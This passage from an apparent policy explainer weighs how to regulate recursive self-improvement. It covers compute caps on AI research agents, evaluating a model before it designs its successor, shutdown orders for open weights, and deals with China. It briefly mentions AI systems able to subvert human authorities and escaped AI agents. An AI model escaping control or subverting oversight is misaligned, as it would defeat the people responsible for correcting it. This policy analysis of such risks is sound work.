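Newsom's office described recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input", according to Random Lengths News. A law that used this definition would be easy to avoid. If Heron designed the next model, ran every experiment and chose the best result, Northgate could have one engineer approve the plan and then claim that there had been human input.

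A broader definition would cover harmless work. Lorica asks whether it counts if a programmer uses a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model, or if the agent runs experiments and selects the best ones. Most AI companies now do something like this, so banning it all would stop nearly all frontier development. Lorica is not sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear definition.

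California's panel avoids some of this by measuring computing power. Suppose Northgate has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them to run agents that do AI research. If the state caps the share at 20 per cent, Northgate must move 10,000 chips to other work. Auditors can check the number from the company's records. Northgate could, however, describe some of the agents as doing maintenance on the training software, and Wiblin warns that the definition of AI research has to prevent such relabelling.

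A fixed percentage cap also weakens over time. If Northgate doubles its chips the next year, the 20 per cent cap allows it 40,000 chips for research agents instead of 20,000. If each agent also needs only a third of the computing power, Northgate can legally do six times as much automated research as before. The state could lower the cap every year or limit the total computing power for automated research, but either would require forecasting how efficient the agents will become.

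It may be better to regulate the point at which a company starts using a new model to develop its successor. Lorica thinks requiring an evaluation first is practical, at least in principle, though he doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals that the public should use a model for three to nine months beforehand, because ordinary customers' use would not show what it might do with access to a laboratory's training systems. An evaluation would give people a chance to find faults in a model before it helped design the next one, though it would not limit the speed of research.

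Superintelligence is harder still to define because nobody has built it. Sobel's bill defines it as a system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This describes the existential worry better than a count of operations does, but a regulator cannot safely test whether a system can overpower the government. The bill would therefore also monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could help someone build such a system. Much of its effect would depend on how officials defined those precursors, and they would again have to use measures such as computing power.

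### Open models and foreign developers

Like a recall, a shutdown order is hard to enforce if Northgate has already published Heron's weights. The state could tell cloud companies to stop hosting Heron, but someone with enough chips could still run it. Auditors therefore need to examine an open model before publication and should assume that somebody will remove its safeguards.

Wiblin argues that California's rules can apply, within limits, to companies that do business there, and that developers could not move all their researchers out of the state within months. Both points are fair for OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither helps with a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights for free and sells nothing in California.

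A cap on automated research could also let such a laboratory catch up. If the cap halved Northgate's speed, a six-month lead would be gone in a year. California could use that year to make models safer, but a longer cap would depend on what other countries did. The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that China's government is already stealing the weights of American models, and suggests that Congress make companies fix their security before they train more powerful ones. This rule should appeal both to people who fear China and to people who fear AI, since stolen weights would undermine an American lead as well as a slowdown.

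A lasting limit on development would need an agreement with China, which would be hard to verify because each country would worry that inspectors in its data centres might learn military or commercial secrets. It would be easier to agree to warn each other promptly about escaped AI agents, because neither country wants the other's agents in its networks and a warning need not reveal how a model works.

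Burnham hopes that the G20, to which both countries belong, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards for members to discuss. But Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV. The Manchester summit also will not take place until 27 November 2027, several months after the summer in which Wiblin fears AI could begin to build its successors almost unaided.
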